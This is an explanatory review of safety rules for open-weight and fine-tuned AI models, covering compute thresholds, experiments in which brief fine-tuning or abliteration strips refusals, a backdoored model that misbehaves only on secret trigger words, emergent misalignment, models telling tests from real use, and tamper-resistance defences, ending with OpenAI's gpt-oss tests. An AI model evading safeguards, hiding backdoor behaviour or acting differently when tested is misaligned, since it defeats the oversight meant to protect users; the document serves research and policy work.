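# Pre-deployment safety requirements for open-weight, fine-tuned and academic AI models

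## What pre-deployment requirements assume about a model and its developer

A pre-deployment requirement is a legal or voluntary duty to test an AI model, reduce its risks or report on it before other people can use it. These requirements mostly concern general-purpose models, such as large language models, which learn from large collections of text and can write, program, translate and answer questions in many fields. That breadth is the main reason for testing them. Someone who builds a chess program knows roughly what it will do, but the developer of a language model may discover only after building it that it can also help with a cyberattack or the design of a pathogen.

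*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and fairly complete statement of the idea. The white paper, by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, proposed safety standards for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

The developer first tests the model for dangerous capabilities, both during training and as soon as training ends. In red-teaming, testers try to draw out a specific unwanted behaviour, such as designing a new biochemical weapon or persuading someone to commit a crime. The developer also checks how controllable the model is, including how often it refuses harmful requests and how well those refusals hold up when users try to get round them.

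The results go into a risk assessment, which considers more than the model's capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues call a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Outside experts then review the work as auditors or red-teamers. They need enough access, money and time, because a shallow audit gives false assurance.

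The white paper outlines four release outcomes based on the assessed risk. If a model poses no severe risk, the developer releases it without further restriction. If testing finds no severe risk but leaves real uncertainty, the developer may keep the model from high-risk parties and monitor it closely for a period, perhaps twelve months. If some uses are severely dangerous and others are safe, the developer checks customers' identities, limits retraining of the model, bans certain applications and closely monitors use. If nobody can reduce the severe risks with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

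A developer's safety work continues after release, because users find abilities that testers missed and new techniques get more out of an old model. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat a light version of the assessment regularly, for instance every three months, tighten the safeguards if the risk has changed, and keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice. One way to keep that ability, they suggest, is not to open-source a model until doing so appears sufficiently safe.

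Part of this is now law in three jurisdictions, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes. California's SB 53 obliges the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act sets duties for the most compute-intensive models, and the Commission can enforce those duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

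The whole sequence fits one kind of developer: a well-funded firm that has a product to sell and can pay for testers and auditors. The firm keeps control of its model after release, so it can monitor, repair and withdraw it, and people use the same model that it tested. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control, and anyone who retrains the model turns it into a different one from the one tested. A university laboratory usually has neither a product to sell nor the money for testers and auditors.

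### Weights and the ways of releasing them

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it does with any input. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Open-weight models are usually not open-source, although many people call them that. An open-source model is an open-weight model whose licence permits free use, study, change and sharing, and many definitions also require the training code and at least some documentation of the data. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence terms and without training code, so they do not normally qualify, as Bengio and colleagues note. Anderljung and colleagues used "open-source" more loosely, for any model freely available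 online whatever its licence, and readers of older policy papers often need to keep this looser sense in mind.

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from closed to open, with examples mostly from 2025. Google kept its model Flamingo fully closed, so outsiders could not use it. Midjourney offered version 7 of its image generator only through a particular application. Anthropic let other people's software send requests to Claude 4 through a programming interface (API). OpenAI went further with GPT-5 and let customers retrain the model for their own needs through an API, while OpenAI kept the weights.

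Release options divide at the point where anyone can download the model, as with Llama 4 and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, also comes with its data and code, under a licence that restricts some uses. The most open releases include weights, data and code with no restriction on use. A developer can work towards open release in stages, giving access to progressively larger groups of users and looking for faults along the way, but it cannot undo the release once the weights are public.

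### What openness gives and what it takes away

When a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can fix it for every user at once, block an account or shut down the service. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Model- and code-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person will still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, because it runs on their own machines or cloud accounts.

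Licence terms are a weak safeguard against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

The loss of control also affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards, such as filters that scan requests and answers, are separate from the weights, and a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Others are built into the weights through training. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Experiments are needed to establish how long these measures withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, and trained refusals have proved easy to remove.

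The case for openness is still strong. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so for most universities, small companies and poorer countries, downloading one is the only realistic way to have a capable model they can study and adapt. Bengio and colleagues give minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples of uses for adapted models. Hospitals and others with sensitive data can keep it on their own machines. Outside researchers can examine the model itself and may find flaws its developer missed. Open models also increase competition and push down the price of advanced AI. Anderljung and colleagues, whose proposals would restrict the release of some models, described open-sourcing as potentially an important public good and urged caution only for the most capable models.

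Much therefore depends on how much danger a release adds. The common measure is marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This measure is sensible, but if each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last and each developer compares its own model with what is already available, every release can pass while the total risk climbs. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn of this, and add that estimating the effect of even a single release is hard.

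In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not establish whether the gap is the same for dangerous capabilities. If it is, a capability that one company releases behind filters could soon be available without them in an open-weight model.

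### The tested model and the model in use

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than its original training used. For example, a company that wants help with contracts might train a general model further on contracts. A person or organisation that fine-tunes or otherwise alters somebody else's model is called a downstream modifier.

A test result applies to the weights that were tested, and fine-tuning changes those weights. This can add abilities or weaken safeguards, even unintentionally. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed fine-tuning among the techniques that can give a model new capabilities after release, along with step-by-step reasoning prompts and access to tools such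 as search engines. But their remedies, restricting fine-tuning and updating the safeguards, only work if the developer still controls the model.

Tests of open-weight models have to anticipate what other people will do with them. Bengio and colleagues write that developers should run the assessments established for closed models, plus additional tests, because bad actors can fine-tune away the protections. They also find it unclear who should be held responsible when a modified open-weight model causes harm. Even an unmodified model may behave differently after release than it did in testing, because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous capability can therefore go unnoticed before release.

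### Training compute

The size of a modification, like the size of a model's original training, is usually given as training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that the training took, in floating-point operations or FLOP. For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The number of parameters is roughly the number of weights in the model. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion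 training tokens. The Commission calculates 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for it, the same figure the formula gives.

Now take a model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 100 million tokens, very roughly the text of a thousand books:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

If the same model was first trained on 15 trillion tokens, that training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 150,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. A few rented data-centre chips could finish the fine-tuning within hours. Fine-tuning this small may be enough to change what the model will do, but any rule that applies only to large amounts of computing won't cover it.

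Lawmakers use compute as a trigger anyway, for reasons given in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. More compute has tended to produce a more capable model. Developers can estimate compute before training starts and know it before release, whereas capabilities can be observed only in a finished model. Third parties, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with spending, so the duties fall on the developers with the most resources. Erben, Negele and colleagues judge the other available measures worse on these counts.

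Training compute approximates capability, which is itself a proxy for danger, and the approximation is getting looser. Better algorithms extract more from the same number of operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become steadily more capable. Developers also now improve models considerably by letting them compute for longer while answering and by training them on text generated by other models. A count of operations in one large training run does not fully capture either method. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and think it is much harder to use them to track a given level of capability.

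Open weights leave another gap, because one developer can publish a model that falls below the compute threshold and someone else can then train it past the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues noted this gap and suggested minimal conditions on the open release of models with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute.

### Who can afford the duties

A compute threshold also sorts developers by wealth. The 2023 white paper suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold and estimated that this much computing would cost nearly $100 million or more. Anderljung and colleagues saw the link with money as an advantage because a developer with such a budget can also afford to comply. They wanted a clear exemption below the threshold to spare "small and academic developers, whose models will likely contribute very little to overall risk." California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and, as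 Kodama and Chen explain, reserves its stricter tier for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

This arrangement is fair as long as danger grows with scale. It is a poor fit for a university that trains a large general model on public money, because the university has no sales to pay for outside auditors and publishing the work is often the point of the project. It also does little to address specialised scientific models, which can be dangerous even when small. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such models out of their definition because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. One of their footnotes describes researchers who used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules. The system identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

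## Experiments on removing safeguards by fine-tuning and on making them last

Since 2023 several research groups have briefly fine-tuned models that had working safeguards and then tested them again. Others have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. The results are discouraging for rules that rely on a model refusing harmful requests, and somewhat better for rules that rely on it never having learned the harmful information.

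### How little fine-tuning it took in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects a chat model's trained refusals. They used Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Both models are now several generations old.

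The researchers assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger model, graded every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 being the worst. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. None of these requests appeared in the test.

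Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred. Because the developers' safety training had used thousands or millions of data points, the researchers inferred that this training changes a model only superficially. The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo did not trigger OpenAI's checks, so a closed model is also exposed if its developer lets customers fine-tune it.

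Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of ordinary instructions and answers that people use to make a model more helpful, and LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection for questions about images.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
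| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

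The results from harmless datasets are probably more important for rules about downstream modifiers. A company that turns a general model into a tutor for high-school students has no reason to attack its safeguards, and may trust the original developer's safety training. It could still end up with a model that answers requests the original refused. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a quick check of another category could miss the problem.

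An honest modifier can reduce the damage by mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. Adding 250 such examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times what it was before fine-tuning. The modifier can also test the new model before offering it to anyone, but testing works less well when the modifier wants to deceive the tester. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a rate of only 4.2% on the standard test, but 63.3% when requests included a few secret trigger words.

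All of these figures measure whether a model complies, not whether its answers were correct or would have helped anyone do harm. A refusal matters only if the model could otherwise have provided something dangerous, and the models of 2023 had much less knowledge than current ones.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals because it can appear even when the user asks for nothing harmful.

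*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on narrow sets of incorrect answers in many fields, not only code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates of misaligned answers for three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports respectively. Each model answered 168 questions outside its own field eight times, giving 1,344 answers per model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

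The same study took pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, and measured how fine-tuning changed the probability of each. All three models shifted towards the misaligned answers, even though only the medical model had produced them. This suggests that quite different training data push a model in a similar direction. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the researchers selected most of the pairs from the medical model's output, leaving only ten for a separate check. Nine of those ten shifted the same way in each model.

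One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on narrow, bad data strengthens the villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for these characters as patterns in the internal activity of four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified patterns linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and suppressed patterns linked to safety and to the role of an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single patterns in well-behaved models, up to 62% of the answers became misaligned. Weakening the patterns brought misaligned models almost back to normal. These results are good evidence that the patterns cause the behaviour, but the 62% comes from direct manipulation and doesn't measure how often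 ordinary fine-tuning has this effect.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activates these patterns, and found stories of villains and domination. A developer can hardly remove all such stories from its training data, since much ordinary fiction contains them.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning was broad but uneven across questions, so a short test may miss it. They also found that the original model's internal activity on a question could partly predict how well aligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. If that holds up, a developer could look for weak spots before release without guessing how others will modify the model.

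In OpenAI's experiments, a small amount of further training on harmless data reversed the damage, even when the data had nothing to do with safety. But whoever fine-tuned the model has to notice the damage first, and a company that fine-tunes a model to answer medical questions will mostly test it on medical questions.

### The same weakness in current models

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tried removing safeguards from more recent models (reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original refused to discuss, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about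 spreading chlorine gas in a crowded room and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

The tool automates a method known as abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusal and needs no fine-tuning. Its creator told the newspaper that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures. Google called abliteration a known technical challenge for all open models and pointed to its internal safety tests before launch.

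The newspaper's test shows that safeguards have become easy to remove. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous this is, because the article does not assess whether the answers were accurate or more useful than a web search. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes the pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark in which, even with safeguards in place, almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing an attack.

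In a larger study, researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, built *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for tampering. They applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, some of which had defences designed to resist tampering. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (2026), the safeguards of all 21 could be defeated.

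### Training a model to resist further training

Two approaches to tamper resistance have received the most attention. One trains a finished model so that later training does not restore dangerous abilities. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known version, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round of training, the developer simulates several attacks, each a short fine-tuning run, and checks how much dangerous knowledge the attacks recover. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less. Without a counterweight this could ruin the model, since a model that has forgotten everything is perfectly tamper-resistant. So each round also penalises changes in how the model handles harmless text. In simplified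 form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

a × (average attack success on θ) + b × (loss of general ability in θ)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims.

The measure of attack success greatly affected the results. Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They got much better results by training the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text, spreading its predictions over many possible next words.

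They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not dangerous itself, and random guessing scores 25%. The table gives average scores after up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps (adjustments of the weights) long.

| Subject | Score with no safeguard | After attacks, best of four other methods | After attacks, TAR | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
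|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept attackers' scores close to chance in chemistry and computer security, where the other methods failed almost completely. But it lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, which is a lot to ask of a developer whose competitors don't accept the same loss. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama. Some forms of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks still defeated the safeguards.

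In harsher later tests, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined several safeguards designed to be durable and cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. Their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, was first released in 2024. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that this work and another group's found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly and made the model less fluent, which is partly why they left TAR out of their own comparison.

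Chance can also make a defence look better than it is. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a new defence, BECON, with an older one called RepNoise, which makes a model's internal representation of harmful text resemble noise. The researchers ran one attack three times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. RepNoise scored 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91 for harmfulness, where lower is better, while BECON stayed between 24.57 and 27.47. The first run alone would have suggested, probably wrongly, that RepNoise was the better defence.

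This instability helps explain why the inventors of defences report stronger results than others find. Inventors often claim that their defences resist hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and reported that the best result confirmed by outside testers was resistance to only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

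### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The other approach is to leave dangerous subjects out of the data a model is first trained on. An attacker then can't recover the knowledge with a few examples and has to teach it to the model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough public test of this idea.

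O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. In the first stage of filtering, a computer program passes any document that contains fewer than two words from a list of biological terms. This clears more than 90% of documents and takes almost no computing. In the second stage, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts checks the remaining documents and rejects those too close to the biology of weapons. The second stage took about 0.83% of the computing used to train the model.

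The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document that the word list flagged, about 8.4% of the main training data. This removed a good deal of harmless biology, but the researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology.

They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the dangerous subjects. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the defences added to finished models. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, but the filtered models did not gain the dangerous knowledge. This may be the most useful finding for a law concerned with honest downstream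 modifiers, because the safeguard lasts without any effort on their part.

The attack was small in absolute terms, though. By the formula for training compute, 305 million tokens on a model of this size take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/1,800 of the model's original training. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training text is the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much the need for such text would slow a determined group.

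Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text beat every defence they tried.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the dangerous text, a person can read it without the model's help. But experts search better than novices, and a model with knowledge of the field may find and combine sources that a model without it would miss. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this with large models.

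The experiment's scale and subject are further reasons for caution. The models were weak for their size, worked only with text and had no training as chat assistants. The questions were multiple-choice, and some multiple-choice tests are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but a score on the remainder is still a rough measure of what somebody could do in a laboratory. Larger models also learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filters.

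Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs precise facts that come from a small share of its training text, but it needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a bad request. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to misuse. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly warned in the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material might fail to recognise malicious requests. Computer security poses a different problem, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit.

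### What a law could require now

A law could require developers of open-weight models to build in durable safeguards. Requiring safeguards that nobody can remove would in effect prohibit open release, because no developer could comply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that no current method gives hard guarantees. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

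A less strict law might set a minimum, such as requiring a safeguard to survive 10,000 steps of hostile training. This would be hard to apply because two attacks with the same number of steps can differ greatly in strength. Casper and colleagues list tokens, compute and effort as other measures of an attack. No standard testing procedure exists, and they warn that poor tests would encourage developers to build superficial safeguards that pass. A minimum based on fine-tuning would also leave out attacks that involve none, such as abliteration. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, without changing the weights.

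Even a good minimum might not add much safety. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to make tamper resistance a meaningful barrier. A safeguard that takes a skilled attacker a week to remove also protects against casual misusers only until that attacker puts the altered model on a download site, where anyone can get it.

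A duty to test and report is feasible. The developer, or an auditor with full access to the weights, would remove the safeguards as thoroughly as possible and then measure what the model can do. OpenAI did something like this before it released gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rate such audits and the filtering of training data among the most important techniques for open-weight models. They call these ratings best guesses, and the institute helped produce the main evidence for filtering, but the case for audits doesn't depend on that evidence. If users can remove refusals in minutes, a test that leaves the refusals in place doesn't measure what those users could do with the model.

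Tools for testing how well safeguards resist removal include TamperBench and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which tests open-weight models with and without their safeguards. Such tests give only a lower limit on the danger because they can't prove that no stronger attack exists, so a law would need to specify how hard testers must try. It could require several kinds of attack, repeated runs with different seeds, a stated budget and testers who did not build the defence. It could also require testers to measure any loss of general ability, since a defence can make a model appear safe merely by damaging it.

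Developers could report their filtering in the same way, stating which subjects they removed, how much text they removed, what method they used and how they checked the result. Most published documents do not meet even this modest standard. Casper and colleagues examined the reports for the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with tests of tampering. A developer may have taken precautions that its report doesn't mention, but a regulator can't tell from the report whether it did.

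A filtering requirement would have to apply to whoever trains the original model, because a downstream modifier can't remove knowledge from the training data afterwards. The modifier can, however, test the model again. A check like the one Qi and colleagues used in 2023 needs only a few hundred questions and is inexpensive to run, but it has to cover subjects well outside the modifier's own field to catch emergent misalignment.

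Existing liability law may push developers in the same direction. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that developers must already take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and might breach this duty if others can easily adapt their models to cause it. After these experiments, a developer would find it hard to argue that the removal of refusals was unforeseeable. A court would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable, given that none is reliable.

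Regulators could also base the release decision on the result of the stripped-down test. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes clear thresholds for open release, alongside stronger safeguards and preparation for misuse. Under a rule based on the stripped-down test, refusals would not count in the developer's favour, and filtering would count only to the extent that the knowledge stayed missing after a serious attempt to restore it. To choose the threshold, the regulator would need to know how much marginal risk a given score on a test like WMDP represents, which none of the tampering experiments measures.

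## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing a model in its modified form

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then tested that version. This test is the clearest public example of a pre-deployment test adapted to open weights.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the models' sizes as 116.8 and 20.9 billion parameters. The larger fits on a single data-centre chip and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker needs little hardware to use them. OpenAI published a usage policy with the models but licensed them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues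 (2026) argue that this licence grants rights too broad to leave room for restrictions on use.

### Building the attacker's version first

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, object that these rates are measured on the published model, whereas a determined attacker will modify it. They therefore tried to build the attacker's version themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. If even that version is not too dangerous to release, the developer can publish the weights without relying on refusals.

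This reasoning depends on nobody else getting much more out of the model than the developer did, so the developer has to assume a strong attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed one who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

That budget is generous. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, so the imagined attacker could spend about as much on modifying the model as the original training run would cost. Lack of expertise is the main thing keeping such an attacker from training their own model.

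The researchers used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities, much as earlier experiments on removing safeguards would suggest. They then trained one version to be better at biology and another at computer security.

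OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. The researchers made no special version of gpt-oss to test this because the model was far below the company's danger level for that ability, and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

### The biology version

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while reasoning. They also gave it biology questions from public and in-house collections, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Early versions of the model had trailed human experts most at finding these mistakes.

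The tests covered knowledge relevant to making a biological weapon and practical skill at working out why an experiment failed. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The table combines the results of Wallace and colleagues with the expert scores OpenAI reported.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
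| Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (a strong individual), 80% (the group's most common answers) | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (group) | Below both | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
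| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (a strong individual) | Below | Clearly above all |

The model was good at answering questions in writing but worse at the troubleshooting that a novice in a laboratory would need most. The released version scored zero on the long written answers because it refused, and the modified version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. An attacker might therefore get much of the same benefit for far less than millions of dollars.

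SecureBio, a non-profit organisation concerned with biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

The researchers also checked whether filtering had helped. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well at biology. The much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance* had a large effect, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering explain the difference.

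### The cybersecurity version

The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They tested it on harder, professional-level challenges and on five simulated networks, where an attacker must carry out several steps in sequence.

On the professional challenges, the modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model could attack any of the simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imply that the models sometimes succeeded when given a rough plan, but OpenAI's model card reports no such successes.

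The training had little effect partly because ordinary gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early, misjudging time limits and mishandling its tools. It did not try the browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

An attacker can also make repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with the formula

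share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

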